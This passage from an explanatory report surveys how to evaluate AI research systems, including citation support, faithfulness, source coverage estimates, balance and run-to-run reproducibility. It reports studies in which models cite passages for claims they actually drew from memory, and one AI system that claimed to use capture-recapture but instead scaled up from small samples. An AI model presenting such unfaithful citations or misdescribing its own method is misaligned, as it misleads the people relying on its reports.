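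The name *Fact Check* is misleading because the score measures whether the cited source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. If the report copies the wrong bus price from a page, the score is 1, but if it gives the right price and cites a page that doesn't contain it, the score is 0. The judge also gives 0 when the page contradicts the claim or the support is unclear, although these cases call for different responses. A contradiction suggests that the report or the page is wrong, while a missing figure may only mean that the reader needs a better source.

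The way the program pairs sentences with citations also affects the scores. Liu and colleagues attach a citation only to the sentence that contains it. Onweller and colleagues also attach a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it. This works when one reference covers a whole paragraph, but if the writer meant it only for the last sentence, the earlier sentences may be counted as unsupported claims. Because the pairing methods differ, the 2023 and 2026 figures are not directly comparable.

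In Jeong's audit of biomedical citations, a judge model read the title and abstract for each of 4,649 citations that led to a real paper, and decided whether the paper supported the claim fully, partly or not at all. The judge found no support in 15.9% of cases, and a judge from a different developer put the figure at 10.6%. Both rates are lower than the one Onweller and colleagues found, but Jeong's standard was more lenient because it did not count partial support as a failure, whereas Onweller and colleagues had no middle category.

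In one of Jeong's examples, an answer about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, the model wrote that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had remained at about 91% and cited a paper by its number in the PubMed database. The number leads to a real paper, but it is a study of eye disease that never mentions a vaccine. Detecting the bad citation would have required checking the paper's content as well as its existence. Even then, the bad citation would not have meant that the efficacy figure was false. The figure was roughly right, and the model had even named the correct trial in its text.

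The true rate of unsupported citations is uncertain. The rate was 16.1% when a judge read the full text of 149 papers instead of the abstracts, so relying on abstracts does not seem to explain the result. But people without medical training who checked a sample flagged fewer citations than the judges did, and their agreement with the judges was only low to moderate (kappas of 0.29 and 0.51).

Jeong also audited the reference answers that a language model had written for the benchmark. Nearly all of the citations led to real papers, but about 74% of those papers did not support the claims they were cited for. Evaluators who graded against such answers would penalize a system for citing better sources. Jeong used the reference answers only as background when drafting the grading criteria.

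Human authors also cite sources that don't support their claims. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 studies that had compared references in medical journals with the claims they were meant to support. They estimated that 25.4% of the references had an error and 11.9% had a major one. Much of the published literature would therefore also fail a standard that allowed no unsupported citations. The studies defined errors differently, so the figures can't show whether AI systems cite more or less accurately than doctors do.

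### Where the citations go wrong

Many research systems consist of several AI agents that pass notes to one another. One agent searches the web, another writes notes on the results, and an agent called the orchestrator assembles the final report. A citation can go missing at any of these steps. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, developed a way to find the step. They compare what an agent wrote with what it had received, and sort the mistakes into four types:

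- *Hallucination*: the agent's input does not support the sentence.
- *Uncited input reliance*: the input supports the sentence, but only through notes that had no citation.
- *Uncited output*: the input had citations and the agent dropped them.
- *Insufficient citations*: the agent kept some of the citations it needed but not all.

The method traces an unsupported sentence in the final report backward, starting with the orchestrator. If the sentence matches the orchestrator's input and has the right citations, the method next checks the agent that wrote that input, and so on until it finds the mistake or reaches an original document.

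The researchers applied this to three open-source systems. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the citation errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. The agents that wrote research notes made mistakes more often, in 70.8% of their sampled sentences compared with 30.9% of the orchestrator's, but the orchestrator writes the final text, and not everything in the notes ends up there. Agents that dealt with one document at a time were the most accurate. When AI-Q's search agent copied snippets from single pages, only 3.8% of the snippets were faulty.

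About 30% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. In the rest, the sentence matched the notes the orchestrator had received, but its citations were missing or incomplete. Low citation recall can therefore come from made-up claims or lost references, and the score alone does not distinguish them. In the third system, TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors in final reports were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often attached a precise, invented statistic to a source that did not contain it.

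Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple changes to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator snippets from the original pages instead of the research notes. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation. Each change raised citation recall from 64.5% to about 70% on 50 questions and left the overall quality of the reports about the same. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The method's judge is also imperfect, and matched people's classifications on 76% of 50 sentences.

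### Correct and faithful citations

The tests so far compare a sentence with a page, so they can't show how the system came to write the sentence. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement. They call it faithful if the system also retrieved the document and the document causally influenced the statement.

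Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The system retrieves one document that contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and another about Berlin's nightlife. The model might write "Berlin" because it learned the answer in training, then cite the first document because it matches, which the researchers call post-rationalization. The text would be the same if the model had relied on the document. The model might also cite the nightlife document only because it contains the word "Berlin", in which case the citation would also be incorrect.

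To look for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents with citations. They took short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of other documents and asked the question again. The added phrase gave no information, so it was not a good reason to cite the altered document. The model still cited it in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, and in 57% when the model had marked the document as relevant but had not cited it before. The 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited in a test designed to elicit such citations, though it is often quoted as the share of citations that are unfaithful. The rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

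Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, came closer to measuring how often models ordinarily answer from memory when given passages to use. They had six open models answer questions from retrieved passages, then replaced a fact, usually a date, throughout the passages and asked again. A model that gave the new fact had used the passages, while one that gave the original, which no longer appeared in them, had answered from memory. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of these claims still carried a citation, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages.

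These rates depend on the size of the change. One model answered from memory 4.6% of the time when dates were shifted by two to five years, and 16.3% of the time when they were shifted by 120 to 200 years. An absurd date is a better reason to disregard a passage, so the smaller shifts are probably a better guide to normal behaviour. The largest of the six models has only 14 billion parameters, and the method has not been tried on the much larger commercial models.

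Abbas and colleagues also tested whether automatic support checks could identify claims that came from memory, and found that the checks did no better than chance. They explain that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so the claim passes the check. This is true in ordinary use, when the document and the model's memory contain the same fact. It does not fully explain the experiment, where the cited passage gave a different date from the answer and a careful reader could have seen the conflict. So the result also shows that the checking programs were weak, and a stronger judge model might have caught more of these claims.

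Some researchers look inside the model instead. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter model the same question with a relevant document and then with an irrelevant one. They copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other to see which parts made it add a citation. Citing depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the answer mattered less than they expected. This suggests that the process that adds a citation can be partly separate from the one that produces the answer. They tested only one small model, mostly on short questions about a single fact.

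A simpler test is to remove a document and see whether the answer changes. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a system that scores this effect separately from whether the answer is correct and whether the citations match the expected documents. The test can miss a document the model used, because the model may find the same fact in another document or in its memory. In the experiments by Abbas and colleagues, measures based on removing single passages were only slightly better than chance at showing where a claim came from.

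How much faithfulness matters depends on what the reader wants to know. If a council member wants to confirm the price of a bus, a reliable page with that price is good evidence, regardless of how the system chose it. Faithfulness matters more when prices have changed since the model's training, because a model that doesn't use its sources will repeat the old figure. It also matters for the conclusion, because a system that chooses electric buses and then looks for supporting pages could produce a memo in which every citation is correct but the search had no influence on the advice.

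### Supported but false, unsupported but true

Oumi, a company that builds models for checking claims, tested whether Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of search results, were accurate and supported by their sources. It used more than 4,000 factual questions with known answers. In February 2026, about 91% of the overviews it could assess had the right answer, but only 39% had both the right answer and full support for every claim. Across all the overviews, the sources supported 67% of individual claims.

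It follows that about 52% of the overviews were right without being fully supported, and 9% were wrong. Even if all of the wrong ones lacked full support,

P(right | not fully supported) = 0.52 / (0.52 + 0.09) ≈ 85%

So an overview that failed the support check still had at least an 85% chance of being right, compared with 91% before the check. Failing is therefore weak evidence here that the answer is wrong. One reason is that the check covers every detail in the overview, so a single unsupported aside can fail an overview that answers the question correctly. Oumi also compared the claims only with the passages Google had linked to, so support elsewhere on the page would not count. Google objected that the question set contains errors and does not resemble what people search for.

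Answers can also become more accurate while their cited sources support them less often. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, which reprints a New York Times article on Oumi's study, reports that accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the cited sources did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, so tracking accuracy alone would have missed the decline in support.

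The same article describes a wrong answer that had some support. Google's overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. Of the three linked pages, one had no date, another was inexact, and the third, from Wikipedia, gave both years. A judge that found "1987" on the Wikipedia page could have passed the claim. Only a source outside the three links, such as the local newspaper's report from 1986, would show the error. People can also write false pages for AI systems to cite, and a support check will pass a claim copied from one.

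A support check is more useful when the source is reliable and the system has misread it. Google's overview also said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, and linked to the organization's list, which includes him. Anyone who compared the overview with the list would have found the mistake.

For the bus memo, the check works best on current facts such as prices and ranges. If the memo cites an analyst who expects battery prices to fall by a third, the cited page can fully support that sentence even if the forecast turns out to be wrong. A page may also recommend electric buses, but its author may care more about clean air, or less about frequent service, than the city does.

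## Whether the relevant evidence was covered

Every citation in the bus memo could support its sentence even if the memo left out the one report that would have changed the council's mind. *Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research assistant asked about a central bank's latest announcement. The assistant relies on the bank's statement and the main news story, but misses the new economic projections, the press conference and the dissenting votes, which are all in the same database. Its answer is consistent with everything it read, so checking the answer against those sources would reveal no error.

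Source coverage is the share of the relevant evidence that the system found and used:

coverage = (relevant sources found and used) / (all relevant sources)

If 100 sources bear on the bus question, and the system opens 60 but uses only 30 in the memo, coverage is 30%. A checker can count the 30 sources used by reading the memo and the search log. The total number of relevant sources is usually unknown, because someone would have to find and judge every document that might matter. Joshi and colleagues note that a company's collection can hold more than 100 million passages and change continuously, which makes labelling the relevant ones for each question far too expensive. Evaluators therefore use a different denominator.

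| Substitute for "all relevant sources" | What it could be for the bus memo |
|---|---|
| A list of required sources, fixed in advance | Ten reports that the city's engineers think no adviser should miss |
| The references of an expert review | The studies cited in a recent review of electric bus trials |
| A list of considerations or viewpoints | Price, winter range, charging, air quality, fares and the case for waiting |
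| A statistical estimate of the total | A number calculated from how much two searches overlap |

### Required sources and expert references

*Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure* listed 30 important articles and reported 96.7% comprehensiveness because its searches found 29 of them. But the paper had also used the list to improve the search, adding words until the articles turned up, so the search probably did worse on articles that weren't on the list. A list of required sources is a fairer test if nobody has tuned the system on it. Even then, it may overstate coverage, because the sources that experts think of first tend to be the easiest to find.

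Relative recall is the share of studies from existing reviews that a search finds. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* describes a test of this kind with 2,014 medical trials from earlier reviews. Of these, 1,456 were in MEDLINE, a database of medical papers, and the best of three search strategies retrieved 1,422 of them, a relative recall of 98%. The other 558 trials were not in MEDLINE, so the same strategy found only 71% of all 2,014. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports a relative recall of 95% against the reference lists of two earlier surveys, and states that this is not an estimate for all the relevant literature.

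*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI research agents find the papers that experts cite. It uses 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models and 3,815 papers that the surveys cite. Zhang and colleagues asked seven agents to find and organize the papers on each survey's topic. In late 2025, the best agent, OpenAI's Deep Research running on the model o3, had a recall of 20.9%, where recall is the share of the experts' papers that an agent listed. Zhang and colleagues later tested three newer agents.

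| Agent | Papers listed per topic | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 | 20.9% | 29.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66 | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 94 | 23.8% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 171 | 25.1% | 8.0% |

Qwen3.8-Max listed almost five times as many papers as o3, and its recall was about four points higher. The comparison is approximate because the newer agents received a topic description instead of the survey's title and were told not to copy existing surveys.

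A recall of 21% measures overlap with the experts' lists, not the share of relevant evidence that an agent found. The experts' lists averaged 53 papers and o3 listed only 35, so its recall could not have exceeded about 67% even if every paper had matched. Experts also choose among papers that make the same point, and an agent gets no credit for citing a different but equally good one. It would help to know how much two expert surveys of the same topic overlap. The agents' instructions also explain some of the lower scores. Three of the original agents were told to leave out papers that were not on the preprint server arXiv, and Gemini's prompt mistakenly described the field as "LLM alignment" for every survey.

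### Lists of considerations

Several sources can make the same point, so an evaluator may prefer to count points rather than sources. Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) did this in *ScholarEval* with 117 research ideas taken from papers in artificial intelligence, neuroscience, biochemistry and ecology. They extracted 1,076 points about the ideas from the papers' peer reviews. One point, for example, was that an experiment on attention had no neutral baseline condition. AI systems then assessed the ideas, and a judge model scored from 1 to 5 how well each assessment addressed each point.

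OpenAI's Deep Research averaged 2.28, barely more than GPT-4.1, which averaged 2.18 without searching. Moussa and colleagues built a system for the task that looks up how similar methods have worked in earlier papers, and it did best with 2.77. All of these systems date from 2025.

Moussa and colleagues caution that human reviews are not always the ground truth. A system gets no credit for a valid objection that no reviewer thought of. They also chose only papers whose reviewers broadly agreed, which makes the reviewers' points more dependable but leaves out many of the questions on which experts differ. Those questions may matter most for a recommendation. The city could get a broader list by asking supporters and opponents of electric buses to each write part of it before anyone reads the memo.

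### Estimating what two searches missed

Capture-recapture is a method that ecologists use to count wild animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second group and see how many are already marked. Searches can be compared in the same way. Suppose one search finds M = 40 relevant sources, another finds n = 50, and m = 10 sources appear in both. The second search found 10 of the first search's 40 sources, or 25%. If the searches are independent, it should also have found about 25% of all relevant sources, so the estimated total is

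N = M × n / m = 40 × 50 / 10 = 200

Together the searches found 40 + 50 − 10 = 80 different sources, which is 40% of the estimated 200. The estimate implies that 120 sources are missing but does not indicate what they contain.

Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches*, applied this to a medical journal. They looked for randomised trials by searching a database and, independently, by going through the journal by hand. The estimated total was 160 trials, of which both methods had missed 2 (95% confidence interval 0 to 6). The simple formula is biased for small samples, so they recommend a corrected version for those. With the numbers above it gives

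N = (M + 1)(n + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 41 × 51 / 11 − 1 ≈ 189

The variance of this estimate is

Var(N) = (M + 1)(n + 1)(M − m)(n − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2)) ≈ 1,728

The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 42, and the 95% interval runs from about 108 to 271 sources. The 80 sources could therefore be 30% to 74% of the total. The estimate is much more precise when the searches overlap heavily. *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews* estimated that a surgical review that included 40 articles had missed 3, with an interval of 0 to 6.

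### Searches that share an engine

The formula assumes that a source found by the first search is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. Two searches through the same engine break this assumption, because both find the pages the engine ranks highly and miss the ones it ranks low or doesn't index.

Suppose there are 200 relevant sources but the engine only ever returns 80 of them. One search finds 40 of the 80 and another finds 50. By chance they would share 40 × 50 / 80 = 25, and the formula then gives

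N = 40 × 50 / 25 = 80

The estimate of 80 includes only the relevant sources that the search engine can return, while 200 exist. The two searches found 65 different sources, so the estimated coverage is 65/80, or 81%, but the true coverage is 65/200, or 33%. Two AI systems from different companies can have the same problem if both use the same search provider. The formula overestimates the total if someone tells the second system to look for sources that the first one missed, because this reduces the overlap between their results.

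Readers can't tell from the result that the assumption has failed. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method on incomplete computer logs whose true number of entries was known. When entries that one log could not record were also more likely to be missing from the others, the 95% interval contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, and it was hardly wider than before. Inexact matching also caused failures. This matters for documents because one study can appear as a preprint, a journal article and a press release, and someone has to decide whether these are the same source. In the first example, overlooking two of the ten matches would raise the estimated total from 200 to 250.

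A checker should therefore ask for the three numbers and the rule for matching sources. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an AI system that had instructions to estimate the size of a document collection by capture-recapture. The system named the method in its work but instead scaled up from samples of about thirty documents per source.

Evaluators can avoid the independence assumption by sampling the records that a search did not collect. *Frontier Lag* (2026) used keywords to collect papers that evaluate language models, then drew a random sample of 9,815 records from 132,899 outside its collection and used an AI classifier to look for relevant papers among them. The results implied that the whole pool held about 4,761 relevant papers. The collection held 7,138 from the same period, so its estimated coverage was 7,138 / (7,138 + 4,761), or about 60%. This method can only detect missed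 papers that are in the pool, which came from two subject headings in one index. When an AI system researches a question on the open web, evaluators have no complete list to sample from.

### Discovery curves

A discovery curve shows how many new relevant sources each extra search adds. If five searches on the bus question add 20, 9, 5, 2 and 1 new sources, the running total goes 20, 29, 34, 36, 37 and the curve flattens. An evaluator can make this an objective check by setting a rule in advance, such as stopping after two searches in a row add nothing. The rule matters because people differ on when the curve has flattened. In *How do changes in flow magnitude due to hydropower operations affect fish*, a reviewer went through reference lists until the number of relevant papers seemed to have dropped significantly, and someone else might have stopped earlier or later.

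The curve should count only relevant sources, since many of the new results will be useless. In *Modular literature review*, a team tested its method with 29 extra searches, which returned 25 records. Fifteen were ineligible, two were already in the collection, and four were cited by eligible articles the team had found. The review would probably have missed the other four. The original search had found one of these, but a reviewer had rejected it by mistake.

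A flat curve may mean only that one way of searching has stopped finding new material. Joshi and colleagues point out that reading further down the results of a query mostly brings up more of the same kind of document, so their method changes the query. A language model lists the topics that an answer covers and writes questions about topics the answer may have missed. The system searches with those questions, and a judge model keeps the documents that add something new. The system repeats these steps until a round adds nothing or it reaches a preset limit.

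On a set of questions about COVID-19 research, 48% of the relevant documents this method found were not among the top 500 results of a keyword search. About 21% were missing even from the combined top 500 of three kinds of search. Human annotators looked at 123 of those and judged that 79% added information to the original answer. But the method found only 22% of the documents known to be relevant, slightly less than the 24% in the keyword search's top 500. It also depends on a language model to generate the missing topics, so any topic the model doesn't generate will not appear on the curve.

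### A curated collection or the open web

If a system may use only a fixed collection, evaluators can read all of it and determine how much relevant evidence was available to the system. However, the collection itself may lack relevant evidence. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, compared answers from a fixed collection with answers from the web before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union. A public information service's AI system answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 expert articles, all written between 2011 and 2013, and once by searching the web. Five social-science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

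The reviewers judged that the web version answered the question in 91.5% of their evaluations and the curated version in 48.5%. When the curated version fell short, it nearly always reported that its material was insufficient. In 35% of the web answers (65 of 187), a reviewer flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Reviewers could flag curated articles only for being out of date, so the two versions' rates of flagged sources are not comparable. In most cases only one reviewer judged the source.

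The web version answered more questions, but it did not necessarily use the best evidence. In 287 answers it never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. Counting flagged sources cannot reveal this omission, because people can flag only the sources that an answer cites. When Einarsson and colleagues ran the same questions through the same model with a different citation format, it cited RÚV 50 times. A coverage score may therefore not apply to another version of the same system. Giving the model a list of trusted websites helped only a little, raising their share of citations from 12% to 21%.

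### Does more searching help?

A wider search should find more of the evidence, but it also gives the system more material to keep track of. Onweller and colleagues, whose tests of source support appear in the previous section, also tested two models under different limits on the number of tool calls, such as searches and page visits. They measured the share of claims that the cited pages supported.

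| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

At every limit, more than 92% of the links worked and more than 92% of the pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model combining many pages mixes up which fact came from which page. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't isolate the cause. Longer research might also lead a model to write more ambitious claims that are harder to support. The large difference between the two models suggests that the decline is avoidable.

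The experiment didn't measure coverage or whether the answers were correct, so it can't show that wider search leads to worse advice. The number of supported claims can rise even as the percentage falls. If a short report made 10 claims with 79% supported, and a long one made 100 claims with 17% supported, the short report would have about 8 supported claims and the long one 17. The long report would also have 83 unsupported claims. Evaluators who reward a system for finding more sources should therefore also measure source support.

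### Ten pages that repeat one study

Counting sources can greatly overstate the evidence when the sources depend on one another. Suppose a council member thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain bus keeps most of its range in winter, and that a favourable road test is twice as likely if it does. One favourable test raises the probability to 67%. Ten independent favourable tests would raise the odds to 2¹⁰ to 1, a probability of 99.9%. But if ten web pages report the same test, the probability should stay at 67%.

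A program can detect exact copies by comparing the text of the pages. Articles that describe the same study in different words are harder to spot. To find them, a checker has to follow each page's references back to the original data, then count studies instead of pages. Some pages give no references, so the checker can't tell whether they are independent.

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines a related measure called source necessity, the share of the listed sources that a reader would need to keep for every supported statement to still have support. In August 2025 it ranged from 5.5% for Perplexity's research mode to 87.5% for GPT-5's. Perplexity's sources supported hardly any of its statements, so its low figure does not necessarily mean that the sources repeated one another.

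Source necessity measures whether sources are redundant, not whether they are independent of each other. If two independent road tests find the same winter range, only one is necessary to support the sentence, although the second makes the figure more credible. But two articles that quote different numbers from a single test both count as necessary.

### One-sided answers

An answer can also draw on many independent sources that all favour the same side. Einarsson and colleagues note that checks on individual sources can't detect this, because each source may be sound. They recommend a separate criterion for balance.

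Venkit and colleagues measure whether answers to debated questions cover both sides. A judge model labels each statement in an answer as for, against or neutral, and the answer counts as one-sided unless it contains at least one statement for and one against. They put 168 debate questions to AI systems, and the share of one-sided answers in the research modes ranged from 54.7% for GPT-5 to 94.8% for Microsoft's Copilot. Many of the questions may have invited one-sided answers. One asked why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, and a system that answers it as asked will give reasons on only one side. The results therefore partly measure whether a system challenges the user's framing.

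The measure is also easy to satisfy, since an answer with 29 statements for electric buses and one against would count as balanced. But an answer may be right to take one side when nearly all the evidence supports that side, and adding a weak objection for balance could mislead the reader.

A memo can score well on counts of sources and viewpoints without addressing the strongest objection. Suppose the city's list has ten considerations and the memo discusses nine. The missing one is that the depot's electricity connection can charge only 40 buses until the grid operator upgrades it in 2031. The memo covers 90% of the list, but the missing one could rule out its advice to replace the whole fleet now. The city could guard against this by asking an opponent of the purchase to name the most serious objection in advance, and by failing any memo that doesn't address it. Someone would still have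 to judge whether the memo's reply is convincing.

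## Whether the same or an equivalent question gets the same advice

If the city's staff ask the AI system the same question about buses twice, they will almost certainly get two different memos. How much this matters depends on what differs between them. Reproducibility means getting the same output when a question is repeated under stated conditions, and a system can be reproducible at one level but not another.

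| Level | What a checker compares | A difference between two bus memos |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The exact wording | "Electric buses cost less to run" and "Running costs are lower for electric buses" |
| Sources | The lists of cited documents | Two different news articles about the same road test |
| Reasons | The claims that support the advice | Savings on fuel in one memo, cleaner air in the other |
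| Recommendation | The option chosen | Buy electric buses now, or keep the diesel fleet |

Code can compare wording and web addresses, but comparing reasons requires a judge model or a person to decide whether two sentences make the same point. Recommendations are usually easy to compare, although staff should decide in advance how to count a memo that suggests buying 50 electric buses as a trial.

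The council cares most about the recommendation and hardly at all about the wording. But two memos that make the same recommendation for different reasons can still be a problem. If one recommends the buses because fuel savings are projected to pay for them, and the other recommends them for cleaner air despite a projection that the savings won't cover the cost, a council member who cares mainly about fares would accept the first memo's advice and reject the second's.

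### Recomputing a result and rerunning the system

People who call a result reproducible may mean that they can recalculate it from saved outputs, or that the AI system would produce it again. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured both. The researchers gave AI coding agents a program that predicts which flights will leave late and told them to improve it. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. When the researchers retrained saved programs from scratch, the scores matched the originals to within about 0.0002. When they gave the same agent and model the same task again, the standard deviation of the scores was typically 0.0107, about fifty times as large.

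This variation makes it hard to compare systems. The researchers ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each, and the best and worst averages differed by only 0.0095. Comparisons based on three runs of each put the weaker combination ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that an evaluator would need 39 to 113 runs of each agent to detect the differences between them reliably. The numbers come from one task and may not apply to written advice, but a city that tries two AI advisers three times each should be cautious about concluding that one is better.

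Saved outputs are still valuable because they let evaluators correct a faulty check and rerun it on the same answers. Yuan (2026), in *Logical AI OS*, tested whether small language models follow explicit instructions, such as a word limit. After Yuan fixed mistakes in the checking program and rescored the same answers, one model's passes rose from 186 to 209 out of 329. Since the answers had not changed, the whole increase came from the checker. Yuan later changed part of the system and had it write new answers, but reported those scores separately, so readers can tell changes to the checker from changes to the system.

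### Why identical prompts give different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one. Each token affects the probabilities of all later ones, so one different word near the start can lead to a very different memo.

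On most servers, a model can give different texts for the same prompt even at temperature 0, which should make the text the same every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which an open model with 235 billion parameters answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

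Rounding can make a model answer the same question differently. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. Adding 1230 and 4 first gives 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the other 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the tiny difference can decide which one gets the higher probability, so the answer can depend on how busy the server was.

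Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order of the additions no longer depends on the batch size. All 1,000 texts then came out identical. The change slowed a separate test job from 26 seconds to 42.

A city that pays for access to a commercial model can't rewrite the server's software or keep the model fixed. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka note that the version of a model behind a given name can change at any time. The web changes too, as people publish and remove pages and search engines alter their rankings. Staff who rerun a question after a month may therefore be testing a different model on different evidence. To measure how much the system varies by itself, they should do the runs close together and, if possible, save the search results and supply the same ones each time.

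### Ten reports from one prompt

Researchers often compare two lists with Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number of different items on either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap between two source lists is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. If one bus memo cites 40 sources, another cites 50, and 10 appear in both, the memos cite 80 different sources and the overlap is 10/80, or 0.125.

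In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) sent the same open-ended cybersecurity question to Google Deep Research ten times on one day in April 2026. They used a language model to extract the named entities from each report, such as organizations, hacker groups and software products, then calculated the overlap in entities for all 45 pairs of reports.

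| What they compared | Median Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|
| Named entities | 0.12 |
| Cited URLs | just over 0.01 |
| Entities together with the URL cited for them | 0.0073 |

A typical report named 162 entities and cited 79 URLs. For two reports of that size, an overlap of 0.12 means about 35 shared entities, and an overlap of 0.01 means only one or two shared URLs. The reports overlapped most on countries and hacker groups, categories with fairly few well-known members, and hardly at all on security products or techniques. For most kinds of entity, the number of distinct names was still rising after the tenth report, so further runs would probably have added more.

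The low overlap in URLs doesn't show that the reports contradicted one another. Two reports would have about the same overlap if each had picked 79 pages at random from 4,000 equally good ones. The researchers counted only exact URL matches, so two articles about the same incident did not count as a match, and neither did two addresses for the same document. They didn't compare the reports' conclusions, and they couldn't tell whether the variation came from finding different pages or from writing about the same pages differently. Language models extracted and matched names, and nobody fully audited that work. The study covers only one system and one prompt, and Pykälä and Kaski do not expect the exact figures to hold elsewhere.

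If staff verify all 79 sources in one report, they have checked almost none of the sources in the next report from the same prompt. So they need to save the version they checked and give that one to the council.

### Where the variation enters

Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, used questions with known answers, which allowed them to compare final answers as well as sources. They ran each question ten times and calculated the average difference between two runs at three levels. For final answers, the difference is 0 if the two runs agree and 1 if they don't, so the average is the chance that two runs give different answers. For findings (the separate factual claims in a report) and for citations, the difference between lists A and B is

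d(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / √(|A| × |B|)

For the lists of 40 and 50 sources with 10 in common, d is 1 − 10/√2000, or about 0.78.

The agent in this study works in rounds of writing a search query, summarizing the results and reasoning about what it has learned. To find out which of these steps causes the most variation, Zhai and colleagues set the temperature to 0 at every step but one. They used a search service designed to return the same results for the same query, and finished all the runs within 50 hours so that the web would have little time to change.

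Randomness early in the agent's work changed its answers more than randomness later. Two runs gave different answers 51% of the time on average when the temperature was set to 0.5 at one step of the first round, compared with 32% when this was done in the third round. An early difference has more opportunity to spread because it affects what the agent searches for and reads next. Of the three steps, reasoning about the results caused more variation than writing queries or summarizing. The experiment used 20 questions and an open model with 30 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

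In this experiment the findings varied more than the citations (0.76 against 0.44), while the Google reports agreed more on entities than on URLs. This difference could arise because Zhai and colleagues tested an agent that cited only six or seven pages per report and used a stable search service, whereas Google's system cited about 79 pages from the live web. Two reports can also name the same company without making the same claim about it. Stability in citations, entities or findings therefore doesn't establish stability in the others.

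Zhai and colleagues also tried to reduce the variation, this time with a larger model accessed over the internet. They made the model write its summaries and reasoning in a fixed format, and had it propose several sets of search queries, keeping only the queries that the sets had in common. On 20 harder questions, the chance that two runs gave different answers fell from 62% to 38%, and accuracy rose from 24% to 36%.

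### The same data and a different verdict

Repeated runs can disagree even when they all have the same evidence and don't use web search. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four AI agents simulated financial samples, each containing 700 months of investment returns and eight series that might help predict them. For each sample, the agent had to build a forecasting model and decide whether it would beat a simple forecast based on the historical average. In 110 of the samples, Liu had generated the returns so that nothing could predict them. An agent raised a false alarm if it expected its model to beat the simple forecast on one of those samples.

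The agents raised false alarms on 16% to 44% of the samples with no effect, compared with 8% for a conventional statistical test. Liu also gave each agent 40 samples, 20 with no effect and 20 with a weak real effect, and repeated each sample three times to see how often all three verdicts matched.

| Agent | False alarms (110 samples) | All three runs agreed, no effect | All three runs agreed, weak effect |
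|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 85% | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 70% | 70% |
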